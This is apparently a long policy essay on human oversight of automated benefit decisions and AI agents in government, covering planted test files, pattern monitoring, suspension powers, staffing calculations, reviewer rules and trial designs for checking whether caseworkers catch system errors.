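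The fictional threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that about one image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect on scores was small. They estimated that without such misalignments, screeners at the airport they studied would have missed 12.8% of the fictional threats instead of 11.7%.

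There is less evidence that the method improves detection of real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mention earlier research in which detection rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that had not, but American performance data are secret. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with frequent targets and immediate feedback, and false alarms remained rare. In another experiment, which used two targets, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the added displays.

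Chen and Howe had less success with simulated tumours. They added enough fake targets to raise the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people read every image. With the fakes added, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they did not become convincingly better at telling images with a target from those without. The experiments were small, but the false alarms matter for a benefits office. Correct outputs there far outnumber wrong ones, so a small rise in the false alarm rate can outweigh the extra errors caught.

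### Planting errors in casework

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests threat image projection (TIP), which inserts fake threat images into airport baggage scans to test screeners, as a model for overseeing automated decisions. A rent office that tried it would mix test files with known errors into officials' ordinary work and tell them, right after they decided each one, whether they had caught the error.

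The test files would need a clear right answer. Whether a bag contains a gun is a question of fact, but experienced officials may disagree about whether a claimant's hardship justifies waiving a debt. Wrongly counted back pay or a summary that leaves out a letter would make a good test. To protect claimants, the files should belong to fictional people, because a planted flag on a real claim could lead the office to refuse it. The software must also stop any resulting letter or payment from being sent.

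Casework is also much slower than baggage screening. An official who decides 100 claims a month and receives test files at a rate of 3% would need nearly three years to see 100 of them. The office could therefore use the results to assess its officials as a group, but should not use them to rank or punish individuals. Some of the test files should contain correct outputs, because otherwise an official could get a perfect score by overriding everything. The office would also need to keep adding new kinds of error, since Becker and colleagues' results suggest that practice at detecting one fault does little to help people detect a very different one.

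Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Immediately revealing each test reduces that danger but may not remove it. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people think such targets are more common. If the same is true of casework, test files would make officials more alert by making the system seem less reliable than it is. That might be worthwhile where a missed error does great harm. It makes little sense for a system that already gets 5% of cases wrong, since officials could practise on its real mistakes.

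A planted file is only one file, so it cannot test whether anyone notices a pattern. To test that, the office could run a drill on a copy of the system, such as breaking the payroll feed and timing how long the monitoring staff take to find the fault.

### Records that reveal a pattern

A pattern becomes visible only if the office records the same things about every case and somebody compares them.

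| Record | Comparison | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for overrides | How often each reason occurs, across officials and months | Errors that officials accept |
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 decisions, by office and type of claim | People who do not know that a system affected their case |
| Appeal results | Share of appeals that succeed, for flagged and unflagged claims | People who never appeal, and wrongful grants |
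| Outcomes by group | Flags, refusals and overrides by employer, pay pattern, age or nationality | Groups the office has no data on |
| Input data | Share of blank, zero or extreme values in each field | Wrong values that look normal |

Reasons for overriding the system are most useful if officials choose from a short list and also write a sentence. If 14 officials each tick "lump sum of back pay" once in a month, a count exposes a fault that none of them could see. Checks on input data are easy and quick because they do not depend on anyone having decided a case correctly. In Allegheny County, where database queries wrongly returned zero, a weekly count of zeros might have revealed the fault.

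A difference between groups is a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault. People with irregular pay may misstate their income more often. To find out, the office could ask experienced staff to redo some of the group's claims without seeing the flags.

Staff also notice things that tables leave out. In *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reports that Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said some employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had reported claims technology producing incorrect information. This second-hand remark does not establish how common the errors are. An agency could find out by counting such reports, and replying to the employees who made them would give employees more reason to keep reporting.

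### When to investigate and who may suspend

An office should set its thresholds before it sees the figures, because a manager with a backlog can explain away almost any bad month. Suppose the rent system normally flags 13.5% of claims, and 40 of this month's claims come from employees of the hospital laundry. The office should expect five or six flags. If nothing is wrong, 12 or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 200, so 12 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the office monitors 200 employers with that many claims each, it will make about one needless investigation a month. A threshold of ten would find faults sooner but produce about seven.

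The office should also investigate at once, without waiting for statistical analysis, if flags suddenly stop, a data field goes blank or two officials independently report the same fault.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, proposes thresholds for declining performance and automatic pauses when results fall outside the expected range. Santoro also proposes that authorities require suppliers to demonstrate such limits before they win a contract. An automatic pause works even when no manager is available, but it can do harm if it stops the wrong thing. In a benefits office, it should stop refusals and debt notices that rely on the system but let payments continue.

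Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer to suspend a risky system but does not specify who in the authority makes that decision. Some Robodebt staff recognised the problem with averaging from the first day but could not stop it. An authority could let many people stop a small part of the system and a few people stop all of it. Any official could disregard the flag on one file, a team leader could suspend flags for one employer's staff for a week, and the head of the service could switch the system off. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and whoever approves it should see evidence that the fault is gone and should not be the person answerable for the savings target.

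Suspending the system protects only future claimants. The office also has to work out when the fault began, find everyone it affected and reopen their cases. It may need records more than six months old, but Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for only six months.

### Harm before the review

Sampling makes it possible to monitor systems that handle too many cases to review in full. However, the EDPS stresses that sampling usually examines decisions after they have taken effect. If the payroll fault began on 1 March, and the office drew its sample at the end of the month and took two weeks to review it, the system would already have produced about 70 wrong outputs. A claimant refused in the first week could be six weeks behind with her rent. In policing the harm can be immediate, because someone arrested on a system's suggestion has lost their liberty even if a person reviews the case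 and releases them the same day.

Sampling also doesn't directly help people outside the sample. The EDPS recommends samples diverse enough to reveal differences between groups, with closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The rent office could also delay all refusals for a few days while it compared that week's flags across employers. This would catch some faults before any letter went out, but everyone it refuses would wait longer for an answer.

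### Agents that carry out many steps

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of steps, choosing some of them itself and using other software. An agent that handles rent claims might read a claim, request the payroll record, write to the employer, calculate the income, decide the claim and send the letter. If nobody has to approve the result, the official is on the loop.

Governments announced ambitious plans for agents in 2026. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates aims to move half of its government operations, services and tasks to agentic AI within two years. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) describes a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses in 33 public bodies. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government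 to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi is spending that sum on a government that would handle routine tasks automatically. These are targets and trials, so they do not establish that agents are deciding individual claims. In the United States, *How Agentic AI in Government Can Transform Federal Operations* (2026), from the trade magazine FedTech, lists the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Department of Labor and the Air Force among the agencies already using agents, partly to expand support for citizens.

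Staff shortages are one reason to take people out of the loop. American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said at an event that the department no longer had the resources for a human in the loop. Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and "report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

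Rojas was talking about IT, where these controls make sense. They would do less to protect a benefit claimant, because minimal privileges can stop an agent from opening medical records it doesn't need but not from miscounting the laundry worker's wages.

Santoro argues that reviewing an agent's results comes too late, because the important choices lie in the agent's objectives and design. This is persuasive for a system that balances costs against fairness across a whole city. But Santoro goes too far by including Allegheny's risk score among the tools that do not wait for human approval, since call workers there decide whether to investigate and often depart from the score. Officials can also find some of an agent's errors in its results, for example by recalculating an income from payslips.

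Long chains of steps make errors more likely and harder to trace. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right in only about 90% of claims. Later steps can also look correct when they rely on an earlier mistake. If the agent records back pay as a monthly wage in the second step, its calculation, reasons and letter will all agree with each other.

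An official on the loop can still check several things:

- Before the agent starts, the official can check which records it may read or change, and which actions it may take alone.
- The agent can be made to wait for approval before steps that are hard to undo, such as sending a refusal or recovering money. For those steps, the official is back in the loop.
- The official can follow a small number of claims from beginning to end, comparing each fact with the original document.
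- Daily totals of refusals, letters and changed records can reveal unusual activity, and a fixed limit can stop the agent if it exceeds them.

Officials cannot read every step an agent takes. At 30 steps per claim, an agent in the rent office would take 240,000 steps a month. Bainbridge advised that if people have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. For an agent, that could mean finishing the income calculation and recording its sources before it starts on the decision.

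The record of an agent's actions should come from separate software, because an agent that misread a payslip will repeat the mistake in its own report. Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities so that the government can track their decisions, according to Aldane in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*. This would help an official find out which agent changed a claimant's file, but not whether the change was right.

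Stopping an agent is also more complicated than switching off a score. An agent stopped partway through a claim may have written to an employer but not yet read the reply, or sent a refusal but not yet recorded the reasons. Before the rent office starts using an agent, it needs a way to list every unfinished claim and enough staff to complete those claims by hand.

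## Specifying, staffing and testing the role

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that governments should stop relying on officials in the loop to make their algorithms safe. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about controversial American risk tools, and sorted them by what they require of people.

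Twenty of the 41 policies, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. For example, Allegheny County assures the public that its risk score does not dictate whether a call worker investigates a family. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that the official must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

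These numbers cover only the documents Green collected, not policy worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern the American risk tools, which Green included because they were controversial. The survey also predates the final AI Act.

### Can officials do what the policies ask?

Green concludes that the vast majority of the evidence is against the idea that officials can oversee algorithms effectively. An authority can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Experiments suggest that people who see a risk score give risk more weight relative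 to other considerations, without realising it.

Green also relies on Bainbridge's irony that employers ask people to check a system that outperforms them, and adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This reasoning is strongest for forecasts, because a judge can't look up whether a defendant will offend next year. But the rent official who checks a fraud flag is establishing what someone earned last winter, and has a letter that wasn't in the software's data. Green acknowledges an exception for Allegheny's call workers, who could also consult other evidence. The later bail studies from the East Coast and Wisconsin have conflicting results.

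The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that an authority cannot assume its officials improve on its system. Green says that how good oversight could become is an open empirical question, and considers it promising to have people decide before they see the system's output.

If an algorithm ignores something relevant, Green would add the missing factor or drop the algorithm. That is the right response to a recurring fault such as the treatment of back pay. But no list of factors will cover everyone, and this approach does not help a claimant whose circumstances nobody foresaw.

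### Does a human check excuse a bad system?

Green also argues that oversight policies legitimize faulty systems and shift the blame to the staff who use them. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for the decision to use such a system.

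Courts can make a similar mistake. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, the court has to ask whether it is accurate and fair enough to do so.

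The AI Act's drafters also hoped that human oversight would build trust in AI and encourage people to adopt it, according to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*. If the oversight doesn't work, some of that trust is misplaced.

These cases show that institutions have used the human check as a defence, but not how often this happens or whether the authorities would otherwise have dropped their systems. Robodebt went ahead with very little human checking, so institutions can introduce a bad system without relying on this defence.

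Green adds that even a perfect check would make unjust uses of AI harder to oppose. Someone who objects to police facial recognition as surveillance would still object if it identified everyone correctly. But this is an objection to using the system at all, which no reviewer of individual cases can settle. An authority therefore needs separate procedures for deciding whether to use a system and for catching its errors.

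### Approval before use

Green proposes "institutional oversight" as the way to decide whether to use a system. The agency must first justify the system in writing. Uses that violate fundamental rights are ruled out. For the others, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far testing has shown the algorithm to be trustworthy, given the stakes.

People should decide alone when the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. When the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can handle most of the decision-making. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm may help only where rigorous research shows a benefit. The agency must also have evidence that its staff can perform the oversight it proposes.

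The public, or a body accountable to it, must then approve the report before the agency can use the algorithm. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council decides after a public meeting.

For the rent office, this would separate two tasks that one piece of software might otherwise combine. Officials could rely heavily on software that had passed good tests to calculate income from payslips, since this needs little discretion. People would still decide whether hardship justifies waiving a debt, which needs a lot of discretion.

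Institutional review can become a formality too. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in American public benefits, points out that agencies consult the public on new rules only after finalising their plans. The standard 30-day comment period may also be too short for a system that took years to develop. The report recommends that agencies involve claimants from the beginning and pay them for their time. If claimants cannot veto a system, they should at least have formal power to obtain information from the agency and its contractors.

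Even good institutional review can't replace the official. A council approves a system on evidence about how it usually performs, and will never see the laundry worker's letter. The EDPS considers oversight during operation potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Green agrees that removing human oversight is "certainly not" the answer. The strongest part of Green's proposal is its requirement that the agency produce evidence for the human check as well as for the algorithm.

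### Three layers for a fraud-flagging tool

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers check individual outputs and can change them before they do harm. Systemic overseers look for problems across many cases and can have the system recalibrated, redesigned or retrained. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. In every layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they pass on problems they can't fix themselves. One person may have roles in more than one layer.

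Their hiring example is the closest to benefits work. Software scores recorded job interviews, and a hiring manager checks each applicant's recording for poor sound or transcription errors. A technician compares scores between groups, and a compliance officer judges whether any reported differences are unfair. They worked through the example on paper and found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

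Suppose a regional benefits agency installs the rent office's fraud system and gets 2,000 flags a week from about 15,000 claims. It could specify the work like this:

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Review officer | Data analyst working with a senior caseworker | Compliance officer outside the benefits service |
| Task | Decide whether the evidence in the file shows undeclared income | Find faults that affect many claims | Check that the agency obeys the law and enforces its contract with the supplier |
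| Information | The flag and its reason, payslips, letters, a list of known faults | Flags, overrides and appeals by group, input data, officers' reports | Complaints, appeal rulings, system logs, the contract, the analyst's findings |
| Powers | Clear the flag, correct the income figure, release the payment | Suspend flags for a group, change the threshold, order a repair | Suspend the system, have past cases reopened |
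| Escalation | Report a suspected repeat fault to the analyst the same day | Report possible discrimination or illegality to compliance, and warn officers of confirmed faults | Report an unresolved breach to the head of the agency and the regulator |

The officer's task is worded as a question about the claimant's income. If the agency asked whether the flag was reasonable, an officer could answer yes and still refuse an honest claim. The specification would also need to cover grounds, approval and protection, which determine whether an officer's authority is real.

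If the laundry worker applied to this agency, the review officer would read her employer's letter, correct her income, clear the flag and report a suspected back-pay fault. The analyst might find 30 similar claims from one payroll company, suspend income flags for its customers and warn the other officers. The compliance officer would then have the agency reopen any refusals the fault had caused. To prevent the diffusion of responsibility that Gaube and colleagues found, the agency should name one person to deal with each reported fault and set a deadline for replying to the officer who reported it.

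Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban make a similar case for systemic oversight. If a tool regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need, they want senior staff to correct the tool instead of expecting caseworkers to adjust every result. They also advise agencies to investigate if overrides suddenly become rarer, because the system may have improved or the officers may have run out of time.

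### The staffing sum

Suppose it takes 12 minutes to review a flag properly, which includes reading the documents, recalculating the income and recording the reasons. The agency's 2,000 weekly flags then require

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 12}{60} = 400 \text{ hours}$$

An officer who also has meetings, training and telephone calls might have 30 hours a week for reviews. The agency needs 14 such officers in an ordinary week, and about 16 on its payroll if each is away for seven weeks a year.

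Now suppose it has four officers, with 120 hours between them. They can review 600 flags properly and leave 1,400 unreviewed, or spend 3.6 minutes on each of the 2,000. In that time an officer can read the flag and glance at a payslip, but may not reach the employer's letter. Such a review might well fail the ICO's test of meaningful involvement, even though every refusal would still have an officer's name on it.

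A small study of exam marking suggests how people respond to this kind of pressure. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for errors they thought the AI was likely to make, concentrating on borderline marks, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Overloaded benefits officers might likewise choose for themselves which files to read, and the easy files aren't necessarily the ones where a claimant most needs help.

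Telling officers about automation bias will not give them more time. The AI Act requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, but the provider does not set the agency's caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say the agency should add staff as caseloads grow and be extremely cautious about adopting AI if it lacks the people to oversee it in the long term.

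### When there are too few officers

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, the US Department of Agriculture official who wants AI agents to do the work and report back, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Will reports that Rojas also wanted more regulation of AI, and would let agents work without a person only if the agency had analysed its networks and had a very good framework for managing risk. A benefits agency with similar cuts would face the same shortage as the department's IT staff, but having fewer reviewers would not make its flags more accurate.

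The agency could raise the threshold so that the system flags fewer claims. If the system performs as it does in the rent office, about 30% of its flags are right, so the 2,000 flags include about 600 claimants with undeclared income and 1,400 honest ones. Suppose the agency flags only the 600 highest-scoring claims, and half of those flags are right. Four officers can then spend 12 minutes on each. The number of honest claimants under suspicion falls from 1,400 to 300, but the agency also stops flagging 300 claimants with undeclared income.

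The agency could also use the system for fewer kinds of claim. In the rent office, only 10% of flags on people with irregular pay were right. At the same rates, these people would account for about 620 of the agency's weekly flags, but only about 60 of the 600 correct ones. If the agency stopped flagging them, it would save 124 hours a week and miss a tenth of the undeclared income the system now finds. With four officers, it would also need a higher threshold, because the other 1,380 flags would still take 276 hours to review. The EDPS suggests that a benefits system should itself identify unclear cases and pass them to a person, but warns deployers not to assume that it will, so the agency would be safer using a fixed rule to exclude people with irregular pay.

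Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when they cannot provide oversight in time. If the agency kept all 2,000 flags and four officers, it would have to pay 1,400 claims unreviewed each week. About 980 honest claimants would get their money on time, and so would about 420 people with undeclared income. That would be expensive, but the agency that chose the staffing level would bear the cost instead of the honest claimants. This would give it a reason to hire more officers or flag fewer claims.

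The agency could also decide not to use the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) warns that too many state leaders start planning how to implement AI before they have decided whether to use it. Without the system, if one claim in 20 contains undeclared income, four officers checking 600 random claims a week would find about 30 cases, far fewer than with a good set of flags. Even so, the agency should not use the system if it won't limit the flags, hire reviewers or pay unreviewed claims, because hundreds of honest people could then be refused every week after a review that gave them little protection.

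Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that an agency that goes ahead with an AI system keep a process that staff can run without AI if the system fails. This becomes difficult once the agency has dismissed the people who know how to run that process.

### Distrust and the second reviewer

Johann Laux, a legal scholar and co-author of *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argues that oversight should rest on "institutionalised distrust". In democratic theory, elections, courts and divided powers guard against officials who may be incompetent or badly motivated, and these safeguards let citizens trust the government more. Laux applies the same reasoning to the people who oversee AI. An authority should justify their role with evidence that they are competent, limit their powers, open their work to scrutiny and let people appeal. It should also rotate outside auditors so that they don't become too close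 to the developers who hire them, although rotation leaves them with less experience.

For the benefits agency, this supports keeping the compliance officer outside the service that has to meet the savings target. It also supports having more than one person decide, but the effect of a second reviewer depends on the rule for combining the reviewers' decisions.

Suppose every officer independently overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones. The table compares the agency's fraud flags, most of which are wrong, with a system that gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong.

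| Who can override | Errors left among 2,000 flags, 1,400 of them wrong | Errors left among 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 572 | 39 |
| Either of two officers | 248 | 46 |
| Two officers who must agree | 896 | 32 |
| A majority of three officers | 494 | 19 |

When most flags are wrong, either officer should be able to clear one alone. If the agency requires a supervisor to agree before an officer can clear a flag, it leaves 324 more errors than it would with no supervisor. When most outputs are right, the second officer is more useful for stopping mistaken overrides. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to make better decisions by pooling their judgments, and suggests adding a third where that is the aim. That suggestion suits the accurate system, but for the fraud flags, two officers who can each clear a flag do better than a majority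 of three.

The second officer would need to review only the flags that the first let stand. Reviewing these 1,148 flags each week would take another 230 hours, or nearly eight more officers. The agency should hide the first officer's decisions and mix in some flags the first officer cleared, so that the second cannot just follow the first.

Real officers would gain less than the table suggests, because they read the same file and tend to miss the same things. Each may also be less careful because the other is checking too.

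### What anyone has tested

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research does not settle which oversight techniques or training work in public benefits programs. Most of the measures above are proposals or have been tested only in other settings.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Public approval before use | Cambridge requires it for surveillance technology, but Green reports no measurement of its effect on errors |
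| Three layers of oversight | Gaube and colleagues worked through four examples on paper, without a trial in operation |
| Staffing that follows caseload, and payment when review is late | Proposals by Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban |
| Supervisor approval for overrides | Already in use in Allegheny County, but Green lists it among measures that still need evaluation |
| Institutionalised distrust | An argument from democratic theory |
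| Deciding before seeing the output | Experiments outside benefits work, with mixed results |

An agency that chooses a design from this list therefore has to test its own officers with its own system to find out whether the design works.

### A trial with known errors

Green found no policy that required such a test before launch. Green would start with members of the public, because experiments with them are quick and cheap, and then test the people who will do the job. The benefits agency could use the first stage to find a confusing screen layout, but it would need the second to learn whether caseworkers who know the income rules can find a wrong flag.

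For example, the agency could take 60 old claims that the system flags and whose correct outcome it has established through a full investigation. If 42 of the flags are wrong and 18 are right, the mix matches what officers will see in practice. The wrong flags should include known faults, such as back pay, as well as some that officers have not been told about. Thirty caseworkers who have not seen the claims would decide all 60, in three randomly chosen groups of ten:

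- One group sees the flags and has 12 minutes per claim.
- One sees the flags and has 3.6 minutes.
- One has 12 minutes and does not see the flags.

The trial would take 276 hours of casework, less than the agency needs for one week of proper reviews. Each group would make 420 decisions about wrongly flagged claims. If the caseworkers with 12 minutes cleared 60% of the wrong flags and those with 3.6 minutes cleared 50%, the trial would have about a four in five chance of detecting the difference. If individual caseworkers varied a lot, the chance would be lower and the agency would need more caseworkers.

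The agency should set the pass mark before it sees the results. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: people can take over when the system fails, they can detect its errors, or they and the system do better together than either alone. Green would allow an algorithm only if the evidence suggests that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. By that standard, the group with flags and 12 minutes must make better decisions than the group without flags. The agency also has to decide beforehand how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal.

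If the flags make decisions worse even with 12 minutes, the agency should change the system or abandon it. If they help with 12 minutes but not with 3.6, the agency should not launch the system until it has enough officers or fewer flags.

Caseworkers who know they are in a trial will probably concentrate harder than they would under a normal workload. The trial also covers only the faults its designers thought to include. Habits change too, and Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms can shift over time. The agency would therefore need to keep testing caseworkers after launch, for instance by inserting test files into their ordinary work.

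The agency can test its reporting routes in the same trial by putting one unfamiliar fault into several files and seeing whether anyone reports it to the analyst. If ten caseworkers correct the fault and none reports it, the agency has found a problem that their individual scores would not show.
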